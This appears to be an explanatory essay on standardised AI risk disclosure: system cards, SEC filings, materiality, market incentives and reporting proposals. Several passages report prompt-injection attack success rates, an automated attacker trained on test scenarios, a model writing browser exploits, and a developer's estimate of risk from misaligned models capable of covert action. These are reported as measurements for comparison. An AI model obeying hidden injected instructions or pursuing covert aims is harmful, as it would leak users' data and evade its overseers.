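# Standardised disclosure of AI risks: what a common reporting framework would need to describe and quantify

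## Who discloses AI risks, to whom, and in what documents

AI risk disclosure is the information that companies building or using artificial intelligence give to outsiders about what could go wrong with it. Laws and contracts require some of it, and companies volunteer much of the rest. It appears in several kinds of document, each with its own readers and conventions, so someone comparing two companies often finds no matching information to compare. A common reporting framework would be an agreed list of items, definitions and units that makes the comparison possible.

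In the first week of September 2026, two large American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, places the model's hacking ability in the lower of two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

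The two companies' ratings don't show that OpenAI's model is the more dangerous hacker, because their scales measure different things. Anthropic reserves its upper tier for a model that runs cyber operations entirely on its own, develops new offensive methods and adapts to stay inside a target. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it either finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's test without meeting Anthropic's. Anthropic's model, which is in the lower tier, still wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser with its safeguards off.

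One pair of figures is closer to being comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan to test for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in text that an AI agent will read. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's model and 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's. But these figures describe a model plus its safeguards, and Anthropic's safeguards handed 23% of the runs to an older model.

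The documents differ more on other subjects. OpenAI measured factual errors in chats that users had already flagged as wrong, while Anthropic measured them on factual questions that its model answered from memory. For misbehaviour, each company mainly compared its model with its own earlier ones. OpenAI counted about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found its model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Because these baselines differ, the email firm cannot tell from the comparisons which product is riskier. Both companies published newer cards in November 2026, but each still uses its own scale.

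### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Suppose a firm's AI assistant can forward files. The hazard is its tendency to obey instructions that a stranger hides in a message. Exposure is the amount of use in which the hazard could lead to harm, which here means the number of attackers who try to exploit it. Harm is the result if an attacker succeeds, such as a leaked customer file. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity.

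A hypothetical example shows why the terms need to be kept separate. Assume that the Gray Swan percentages apply to real mail, although they would not apply exactly, since Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked across many models. A firm that uses the 1.0% product and faces 300 persistent attackers a year should expect three leaks, while a firm that uses the 8.5% product and faces 20 should expect fewer than two. Despite fewer leaks, the second firm may still carry the greater risk if its assistant can open medical records and the first firm's can open only brochures.

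Stating the risk of an AI model requires information from both its developer and its deployer. The developer builds the model and can measure the hazard, while the deployer puts the model to use and knows most about exposure and severity.

### The documents

Developers write system cards, mostly for people who will build on the model, regulate it or study it. No standard specifies what the cards must contain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *GPT-5.6* that an OpenAI card from earlier in 2026 lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain. Anthropic ran most of its September tests itself, with some outside testers. That falls short of assurance, an independent check that a disclosure is accurate and complete. The law now covers some of this disclosure, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the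 code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

A risk report is a developer's periodic argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its case on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) with eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at covert action, and then lists limitations. Anthropic publishes these reports under its own safety policy, with redactions. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Other developers may use "low" to mean a different level of risk.

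Companies with shares on US markets must file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a section on risk factors, which lists what could harm an investment in the company. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, 2025), written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others. Of these companies, 82% disclosed the risk of breaking technology law or incurring liability in their financial reports, and none did so in AI-specific reports. Disclosure of bias and discrimination was spread across more kinds of report, with 36% of companies covering them in financial reports, 22% in sustainability reports and 44% in AI reports. Only 20% mentioned risks from their vendors' use of AI in any report. The review recorded whether a company mentioned a topic and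 counted borderline cases as coverage, so the percentages are more likely to overstate disclosure than understate it.

Sustainability reports cover a company's effects on people and the environment and, in many cases, how those matters affect its finances. The EU requires some large companies to publish them under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), and many companies elsewhere publish them voluntarily. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* cites a KPMG figure that 96% of the world's 250 largest companies report on sustainability. None of the main standards has a topic for AI, so a company that considers AI important has to decide for itself what to write about it.

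An incident report documents an event in which an AI system caused harm. Some also record near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. Companies, users and researchers write incident reports. California and the EU require developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to report the most serious incidents to a public authority.

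In a procurement questionnaire, the buyer writes the questions and the supplier answers them, usually in private, so one customer may know what another does not. A contract can make the answers binding. Partnership on AI (2026) expected the EU AI Act to add a legal duty for AI providers to give deployers the documentation they need for their own compliance. However, an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force").

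### Who reads which document

An annex to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, matches eight types of document with six audiences. It labels a match "primary" if the audience uses the document widely and companies often write it for them, "relevant" if the audience often uses it but others are its main readers, and "limited" if some of the audience may use it.

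| Document | Investors | Civil society and labour | Regulators | Enterprise clients and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings or equivalent | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| ESRS sustainability statements | Primary | Primary | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
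| Voluntary sustainability reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
| Transparency reports (user data, content policy) | Limited | Primary | Relevant | Limited | Limited | Primary |
| Reports under specific regulations | Limited | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Relevant |
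| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

Investors' primary documents are SEC filings and ESRS statements, which describe companies, while enterprise clients' are system cards and incident reports, which describe products and events. Insurers need both kinds because they cover companies against losses caused by their products. Regulators use five primary documents, more than any other group. Safety researchers get little from financial filings.

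The ratings are Partnership on AI's general judgement, and it adds that needs vary among readers. The table leaves out procurement questionnaires and has no separate row for risk reports. Still, it shows that a framework will miss some of the people who need the information if it improves only one kind of document.

### Materiality

In formal reporting, companies have to disclose only material information, meaning information that could reasonably change a reader's decision if it were left out, misstated or obscured. What counts as material therefore depends on the reader. Financial materiality covers information relevant to investors, lenders and other creditors, while impact materiality covers effects on people and the environment, for readers such as civil society groups, governments and academics.

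If an email assistant leaks the medical records of two hundred people, the harm to the patients is serious, but the cost to a very large company may be too small to sway an investor. The leak could then be material only for its impact on people. If customers leave or a court awards heavy damages, it becomes financially material too, which is why Partnership on AI treats impact and financial materiality as interconnected.

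Standard-setters use different definitions of materiality. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) uses financial materiality, the Global Reporting Initiative uses impact materiality, and the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) use both. Two companies with identical leaks can therefore follow their respective rules and publish different things. Company size matters even under the same rule, since a loss that threatens a small supplier may be immaterial to a large company. Each company also makes the judgement about itself, so a reader who finds nothing about a risk cannot easily tell whether the company judged it immaterial or never assessed it.

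### Four headings from climate reporting

Most sustainability standards use the same four-part structure, which comes from climate reporting. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

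The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, created the ISSB in 2021 to write a global baseline of sustainability reporting for investors. The board built on the work of the task force and other investor-focused initiatives. Its first two standards, issued in 2023, keep the four headings. IFRS S1 covers sustainability in general and IFRS S2 covers climate. The ESRS use nearly the same headings but widen the third to include impacts and opportunities, and Partnership on AI has adopted that version in its AI draft.

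For AI, governance covers who on the board and in management is responsible for the technology. Strategy covers how AI could affect the business and, in the wider version, other people. Risk management covers how the company finds, ranks and handles the dangers, and metrics and targets are the numbers it uses to track them. Companies can describe the first three in prose, but the fourth needs an agreed quantity. The climate precedent helps only partly here, because climate reporters can count tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while AI has no such common unit. Allison-Hope and colleagues list the absence of quantitative metrics among their main findings.

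### What makes two disclosures comparable

Two figures are comparable when they share a definition, unit, scope, period and method. Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking ratings are not comparable because their definitions differ. Differences in the other four are easier to miss, and Anthropic's prompt-injection results illustrate three of them.

Besides the fixed benchmark, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 without extra defences, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The second rate is higher because a single success is enough for a scenario to be counted. With Anthropic's added detectors, success fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 of 40 scenarios, so a reader has to know whether a figure describes the model alone or the product with its defences.

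The test method matters most here. In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, attackers succeeded only 0.3% of the time within fifteen attempts. The automated attacker did far better because Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios used in the test, with earlier Claude models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

These documents also cover different periods, which is a less obvious problem. A system card describes a model at release, an annual filing describes a financial year, and Anthropic's August risk report covers its models as of 15 July. Tests also change. OpenAI cautions that readers should not generally treat scores from its earlier cards as directly comparable with those in its latest ones, so even one company's scores may not form a consistent series over time.

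Common templates would help with layout, but two companies can fill in the same template with figures that differ on all five counts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets and took comments on them until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

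People who want better disclosure disagree about where to start. Advocates of market metrics want one set of numbers on incidents, capabilities, error rates and compute allocation (how a developer divides its computing power among training, experiments, safety work and serving users), so that insurers, investors and buyers can price risk. Others, including Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), would extend the reports investors already receive to cover AI's material effects on a business. Supporters of expert review would first send detailed evidence to regulators and qualified assessors, because they doubt that outsiders can interpret raw test results. Sceptics would delay any standard until the measures are sound enough to support one.

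## The case for one set of metrics that markets can use

Insurers, purchasing managers and investors already decide which AI systems to cover, buy or fund, and on what terms. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that these decisions could push companies towards safer AI if everyone based them on the same standard information.

Tomei and colleagues treat uncertainty about AI risk as a market failure, meaning that prices leave out something buyers and sellers would need to know or pay for to reach a good result. Companies don't measure or reduce the costs AI could impose on them, and prices leave out the costs it could impose on other people, which economists call externalities.

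Tomei and colleagues present better information as a way to speed up the use of AI as well as to make it safer. As evidence, they point to large companies that recognise AI risk as a business risk but hold back from using AI because they lack the tools to deal with it. To keep up their sales, some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses.

### Four ways for markets to reward safety

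Tomei and colleagues call insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence "market governance mechanisms", meaning processes that tie financial rewards to results that society wants.

Insurers can encourage customers to take care by charging careless ones more, refusing to insure them or excluding certain losses. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property in the United States, where premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters. Owners responded by fitting new roofs and correcting their valuations, which helped them negotiate better rates. A firm might likewise get cheaper cover for an AI agent if a person had to approve its payments. But a property insurer can inspect a roof and look up past storm claims, whereas AI models are opaque. Many firms also rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across several industries at once. Tomei and colleagues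 acknowledge both problems and expect the market to need legal and scientific advances before it works well. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers are excluding AI risks because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist.

Auditors can check a company's claims against confidential material and publish only their conclusion, which eases the conflict between outside scrutiny and commercial secrecy. In procurement, a supplier that wants a large contract has to meet the buyer's terms, and terms that many buyers repeat can become a common standard. Investors carry out due diligence before committing money, and a bad finding can raise the company's cost of capital or end the deal.

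Insurers, hospitals and pension funds need information about the same AI products, but at present each may send a developer a different questionnaire. With one set of metrics, an auditor could check a figure once and all three could use it.

### Giving up detail

Tomei and colleagues accept that a standard metric leaves things out, because most of the people whose decisions they want to influence are not specialists. A purchasing manager can compare two percentages but usually can't judge the design of the tests behind them.

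The prompt-injection results in the September 2026 system cards show what the manager would gain and lose. Anthropic's 1.0% and OpenAI's 8.5% are easy to compare, but the figures don't show that an older model handled some of Anthropic's runs. That omission may not matter to a buyer who gets the same safeguards, but it matters a great deal to one who plans to use the model without them. Simplified figures do little harm if they still rank the products correctly for the reader's purpose, but if they reverse the ranking, the market will reward the riskier product.

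Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that public information can support sound judgements about the most capable systems, because many important details are confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They still want a simple scale for outsiders, and propose four AI Assurance Levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues would simplify the evidence after experts have examined it, whereas Tomei and colleagues would have companies publish simplified information directly, for auditors and several other groups to use.

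### The two formulas

Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula from finance to show how uncertainty affects a decision about AI:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

X is the uncertain financial result of a project. E(X) is its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. σ(X) is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around that average. λ is the decision-maker's aversion to risk, and RAV is the risk-adjusted value, the guaranteed sum that the decision-maker considers as good as the project's uncertain result.

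Suppose a bank is considering an AI assistant for its customers. It expects to gain $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and its λ is 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is $10 million − 0.5 × $8 million = $6 million. A more cautious bank with a λ of 1.25 would value the same project at zero.

Another formula brings in missing information:

λ(I) = λ₀ · exp(sI)

Here I is the degree of information asymmetry, the gap between what the seller and the buyer know about a risk. λ₀ is the buyer's risk aversion when there is no gap. s measures how strongly the buyer reacts to a gap, and exp is the exponential function. Tomei and colleagues plot the formula for s = 0.5 and s = −0.5.

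If λ₀ is 0.5 and I is 1, a bank that ignorance makes more cautious (s = 0.5) has a λ of about 0.82 and values the assistant at about $3.4 million. A bank that ignorance makes bolder (s = −0.5) has a λ of about 0.30 and values it at about $7.6 million. Full disclosure would reduce I to zero, and both banks would then value the assistant at $6 million, so the cautious bank would become keener on AI and the bold one less keen. The bold case fits Tomei and colleagues' account of periods of hype, when low values of λ lead companies into riskier investments.

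The formulas illustrate the argument but can't yet be used to price a real product. The variable I has no natural unit, and because s and I appear only multiplied together, doubling the scale of one and halving that of the other doesn't change the results. To estimate the benefit of a particular disclosure, one would first have to decide how to measure the information it added.

### The seven targets

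Tomei and colleagues name seven subjects on which companies should standardise their disclosures. For each, a company could describe its practice and report a count. The entries in the two right-hand columns are examples.

| Target | What a company could describe | What it could count |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance and privacy | Where training data came from, under what licences, and how the company handles personal data | Share of data from each type of source |
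| Energy | How the company designs efficient data centres and algorithms | Electricity used per training run or per thousand requests |
| Compute allocation | Which activities the company places in each category | Share of computing power for training, experiments, safety work and serving users |
| Intended behaviour | The rules the model should follow, and who sets them | Share of test cases in which the model follows them |
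| Interpretability | The methods staff use to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings | How often those explanations correctly predict what the model does |
| Open-source practice | Which code, data and model weights the company releases, and on what terms | Number of components released |
| Adversarial testing | Who attacked the system, with what access and for how long | Share of attacks that succeeded within a fixed number of attempts |

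Of these counts, adversarial test results come closest to measuring a hazard, provided that the companies face the same attacks. Energy use matters for costs and the environment, but it won't help an insurer judge whether an assistant will leak customer files. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which builds on the work of Tomei and colleagues, treats energy efficiency as a goal in its own right and proposes a market scheme to improve it, so that AI is more accessible and sustainable.

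Compute allocation measures effort, so a developer that spends a tenth of its computing power on safety may get better results than one that spends a fifth. Companies may also disagree about which experiments count as safety work. Scores for intended behaviour depend on how strict the rules are, so a model that nearly always follows lax rules could outscore one that usually follows strict ones. It isn't clear whether releasing more models as open source is safer, because publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect it but also remove its safeguards.

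None of the seven targets measures the number of incidents or the money lost, although RAV depends on the size and spread of financial results. An insurer who learns that a developer tests its models heavily would still have to guess how much that lowers σ. Incident records, with figures for how much the models were used, would help more with that estimate. The targets also concern developers more than deployers, so they leave out most of the information on exposure and severity.

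Publishing all this could expose trade secrets and burden small firms. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can conflict with intellectual property, and they would adjust what they ask of each company according to its size.

### Rare disasters and standard deviation

A standard deviation doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from ordinary ups and downs. Suppose the bank can choose between two projects. One has an even chance of gaining $18 million or $2 million. The other gains about $10.25 million in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses about $243 million in the remaining case. Both have an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $8 million, and therefore the same risk-adjusted value of $6 million, but a regulator would care a great deal which one the bank chose.

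The result is worse if the company can't pay for the disaster. If a small firm takes on the second project and can lose at most $20 million before it goes bankrupt, the expected value from its point of view rises to about $10.2 million and the standard deviation falls to just under $1 million, which gives a risk-adjusted value of about $9.7 million. The project looks much better to the firm, even though other people would bear most of the loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists judgment-proofness among the reasons that companies take too little care. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also finds that market forces discipline companies most for accidents that hurt their own customers and for small losses generally.

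Standard finance theory predicts that shareholders will demand extra returns only for risks that affect many companies at once, because a shareholder with stakes in hundreds of companies can absorb the failure of one chatbot. Even full disclosure of a product's faults might therefore have little effect on a large developer's cost of capital, unless the faults also reduced its expected profits.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether investors demand extra returns for holding shares exposed to AI risks. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted them by subject using an existing catalogue of AI risks, and measured how closely each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news. Four of the catalogue's seven categories produced a usable measure, and only exposure to misinformation news was reliably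 linked to returns. The shares most exposed to it earned about 0.5% a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for the usual market factors. The peaks in that news mostly came from AI laws and policy, so Shen interprets the extra return as a reward for bearing uncertainty about AI rules. Safety failures were not among the four categories, so the study doesn't show whether investors price them. It also covers only news, so it can't show how investors would react to standard metrics.

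### Missing information and beliefs

Tomei and colleagues put missing information into λ, the buyer's taste for risk. It would fit more naturally in E(X) and σ(X), the buyer's beliefs about what will happen.

The difference shows up when a disclosure contains bad news. The cautious bank values the assistant at $3.4 million while it knows little about it. The supplier then publishes full test results, which show that the assistant gives customers wrong information about their accounts far more often than the bank had assumed. The information gap has closed, so I falls to zero. If E(X) and σ(X) stay the same, the formula now gives $6 million, and the valuation rises despite the bad news. A sensible bank would lower its expected gain, E(X). If it now expected $4 million, with the same spread, the risk-adjusted value would be zero and it would drop the project.

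This flaw weakens the formula more than the case for disclosure, because an older argument for disclosure rests on what buyers believe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which sellers know a car's quality and buyers don't. Suppose a careful supplier's product is worth $10 million to a buyer and a careless supplier's is worth $4 million, but the buyer can't tell them apart. If the two are equally common, the buyer will offer no more than $7 million. A careful supplier with costs of $8 million will then leave the market, and the careless one will remain. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same process among frontier developers, because a careless company can copy a careful one's claims at much lower cost.

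*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that disclosure helps only if buyers can believe it, so it places most value on evidence that is hard to fake, such as audits and certification. If no one checked the entries in a standard template, careless suppliers could use it to present the same claims more neatly.

### Harm to outsiders

The bank's assistant might also hurt people who are not customers, for instance by exposing third parties' details from a customer's messages. Suppose the expected cost of that harm is $3 million. If nobody makes the bank pay, E(X) stays at $10 million and the bank still values the project at $6 million. If a court makes it pay in full, E(X) falls to $7 million and the value to $3 million, assuming the same spread.

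Tomei and colleagues recognise this limit. They define E(X) as the private return, which leaves out externalities unless someone explicitly adds them, and they note that σ(X) may miss fines and legal liability. They also claim that using the formula leads companies to take account of externalities, but this is true only when a court, a regulator or angry customers have already attached a cost to the harm. Disclosure can help, since customers may leave a company once they learn what it does to others, but many won't know the victims or care enough to switch. Tomei and colleagues want market mechanisms to work alongside regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society's interests.

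Later work supports that concession. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains over fees with each firm. The firms, which bear the cost of accidents, can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

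Competition makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer, on the other hand, may invest too little. Its safety work benefits every firm, but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. When the firms pay by subscription and also do their own training, and the developer has half the bargaining power, it can end up doing a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. (That figure assumes that the developer's training data carries over only partly to the firms' tasks, with a transfer parameter of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1.)

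In Tsoy's model, each participant can see what the others did at earlier stages, so the developer's underinvestment doesn't come from hidden information and better disclosure wouldn't fix it. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards would raise investment, although strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count harm to consumers from accidents, so it probably understates how far private incentives fall short.

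*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that where harm to outsiders is large and information is very unequal, disclosure alone won't restore incentives, so liability rules must. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that regulators must first enforce standard incident reports and disclosure formats, since underwriters otherwise can't price extreme losses. It would also require operators of highly autonomous commercial AI agents to post financial guarantees proportional to the harm they could do. Trout takes a similar view on insurance and proposes a narrow requirement that the few largest developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, agree that markets have a part to play, since most of the people who understand AI best build and sell it, but they question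 whether markets are enough.

Governments could also put a price on the danger directly. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes risk-weighted permits for computing power, so that a developer would pay for the danger its work creates whether or not its customers noticed. The cost of the permits would enter E(X) automatically. Christoph prefers to regulate computing power because judgements about a model's abilities are more subjective, but whoever set the risk weights would still need some evidence about those abilities and a record of how much computing power each developer used.

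## The case for putting AI risk into investors' existing reports

Companies listed on US markets must already tell investors what could hurt the business, and they can be fined or sued for misleading them. Strauss and colleagues, who run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, would use that system for AI before building a new one. They would start with AI's effects on a company's operations, customers and earnings, and give less weight to abstract measures of what a model can do.

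Most of the information appears in three forms. Form 10-K is the annual report, which includes the risk factors. Form 10-Q updates it each quarter, and Form 8-K reports important events, usually within four business days.

In US law, the test of what belongs in investors' reports is materiality. Under Supreme Court case law, a fact is material when a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. When an event may or may not happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose a lender discovers that its AI system may have overcharged borrowers, and its lawyers see a one-in-ten chance of a $400 million refund, an expected cost of $40 million. A lender that earns $200 million a year would probably have to disclose the problem, because the expected cost is a fifth of its annual profit. A lender that earns $20 billion a year might reasonably decide not to.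 The courts have set no numerical cut-off, so careful lawyers can disagree about the cases in between.

### An AI version of the cybersecurity rule

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (Item 1.05 of Form 8-K). Companies must also describe in each 10-K how they manage cyber risks and who oversees that work, under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which governs the non-financial parts of company reports. They had time to prepare because SEC staff had published guidance on the subject in 2011.

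Strauss and colleagues would repeat the sequence for AI. The SEC would first issue guidance explaining how its present rules apply and defining a material AI incident in plain English. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that forces a company to put things right with its customers, and the sudden loss of a third-party model that a product depends on. The SEC would then add an item to Form 8-K for such incidents. Replacing a model would require a report only if it meaningfully affected the business.

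Companies would add a section to their annual 10-K explaining where they use AI, who is responsible for it, how they test and monitor it, and which outside suppliers they rely on. Machine-readable tags would let analysts search these disclosures across thousands of filings.

Under this plan, companies would use technical measures mostly internally. Staff would monitor figures such as loan denial rates, fraud detection and the rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). A statistically significant change from the usual level would prompt the lawyers to consider a filing, but wouldn't settle whether the event was material. An insurer reading the resulting 8-K would learn that something had gone wrong at one company, but might not learn how often such problems occur there or elsewhere.

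The cyber model also suits outages, which have a start time, better than gradual AI failures. A lending model that drifts a little every month has no obvious incident date, and the company may be the only party able to notice the drift.

Strauss and colleagues think the cyber rule has worked, since companies now report incidents faster and more comparably. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, are more guarded about SEC intervention in general. They cite research in which companies wrote more about cyber risks after the agency issued guidance, but note that scholars still dispute whether the quality of disclosure improved.

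To show that AI needs similar treatment, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified two-thirds of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text as positive in tone and 18% as negative. Many of the filings announced commercial agreements, such as model licences and cloud contracts. Companies also relied heavily on Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, which Strauss and colleagues take as a sign that firms don't know where AI events belong.

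The tone of these filings is weak evidence that companies are hiding failures. Companies use Form 8-K to announce deals, so good news is to be expected, and nobody has a list of the material AI failures that went unreported. The number of filings makes a better case for the annual section. Amazon made only 14 and Microsoft 10 in almost three years. A contract that would transform a small firm hardly matters to a company of that size, so a form that depends on single material events will miss much of what the largest companies do with AI.

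### The Investor Advisory Committee's version

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee backed a more modest plan on 4 December 2025, with fourteen members in favour, two against and two abstaining (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025).

The committee wants companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and to disclose how the board oversees its use, if it does. Where the effects of AI are material, companies would report separately on their internal operations and on their products for consumers. For example, an airline might explain how AI influences its ticket prices, and any employer might report job cuts. The committee would fit all this into existing items of Regulation S-K and give companies up to a year to prepare, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*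 (2025).

The committee asked for a definition of AI, which would affect how well investors can compare companies' reports. One option it suggested is to let each company write its own. A bank that counts its old credit-scoring software as AI would then report far more AI than an identical bank that counts only chatbots. The committee's other option, a definition from a 2020 federal law or from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would make reports easier to compare. Neither option would produce incident counts or error rates, which the committee did not request.

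Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, rejected the idea the same day. In his *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that existing rules already require companies to tell investors when AI materially affects their results, risks or business model. He warned against prescriptive requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce, questioned the need to make companies conform when industries use AI in different ways.

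The proposal on boards faces another obstacle. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Financial Innovation*, delivered at the committee's first meeting of 2026, Atkins objected to rules that make companies either follow a governance practice or explain why they don't, calling this "regulation by shaming". He wasn't discussing AI, but a company that had to admit that no director oversees its AI would feel that kind of pressure.

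### The Partnership on AI draft

Partnership on AI's July 2026 draft would put more into reports than either American plan, because it covers harm to people as well as harm to the company. It lists AI issues for companies to consider when they apply the standards they already use, under the four headings taken from climate reporting, and creates no new duties.

Answers to some of its questions would give investors facts they rarely get. The strategy questions cover the percentage of revenue that comes from high-risk uses, such as hiring decisions, policing and mental health advice, and how contracts divide liability between suppliers and customers. The risk management questions cover the thresholds for telling the board about a problem or making it public. It suggests ranking harms to people by how many they affect, how serious they are and whether the company can undo them.

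The fourth heading, metrics and targets, is much less detailed. Partnership on AI concedes that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many of AI's impacts and risks are "not suited to numeric measurement". It lists things a company might measure, including system performance, audit results and incidents, but gives no units or formulas and leaves the choice to the company. It also warns that a number may not be material without an explanation.

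Two competitors could therefore follow the whole draft without publishing any of the same metrics. The share of revenue from high-risk uses is the best candidate for a shared metric, since an auditor could check it against the company's accounts once everyone agreed which uses count as high-risk. It would measure exposure but not how well the products work.

In the United States, the half of the draft that covers harm to the public has no clear place in official filings. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), a July speech, Atkins argued that materiality is inherently financial and that "double materiality", the European combination of financial and impact materiality, has no basis in American case law. On that view, a harm to the public would belong in a 10-K only if it was likely to affect investors' returns.

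### What companies disclose now

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual 10-K filings, from over 7,000 companies, for AI-related words. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. A random check of 385 found two false matches, but the search would have missed any company that described AI in other terms. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business descriptions, so many of the warnings come from firms that probably don't see AI as central to their work.

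They then read the AI risk statements of 50 companies closely. Legal risks, such as new regulation and lawsuits, took up an average of 11 sentences per filing, and competitive risks took up eight. Wider risks to society, including fraud, cyber attacks and bias, took up five. None of the companies mentioned AI's environmental harm, the jobs it might displace or dangerous capabilities.

The big technology firms tended to attribute the wider risks to others. Meta warned that it may not have insight into how third parties use its AI. Cognizant, an IT services company, came closer to giving investors useful information when it wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias could reduce its profit margins. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found boilerplate in every group of companies, but they had no systematic way to measure it, so they can't tell whether it is getting worse.

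Published figures on AI disclosure by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, range from 40% to 72%. The Investor Advisory Committee cited the low figure, which is the share of companies that provide AI-related disclosures. The same source found that 60% see AI as a material risk, so it apparently used a stricter test for a disclosure than for a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted the companies that named at least one material AI risk in 2025 and got 72%.

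These counts could all be accurate, because small changes in the question change the answer a lot. In the 2024 filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched, 51% of companies mentioned AI somewhere, 43% mentioned it in the risk factors and about a quarter mentioned it in the description of the business. The date also matters, because the share of companies with AI risk factors grew sevenfold in the two years to 2024. A claim that "most large companies disclose AI risk" means little without the date, the section of the report and how much a company had to write to be counted.

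### The MIT study of 200 companies

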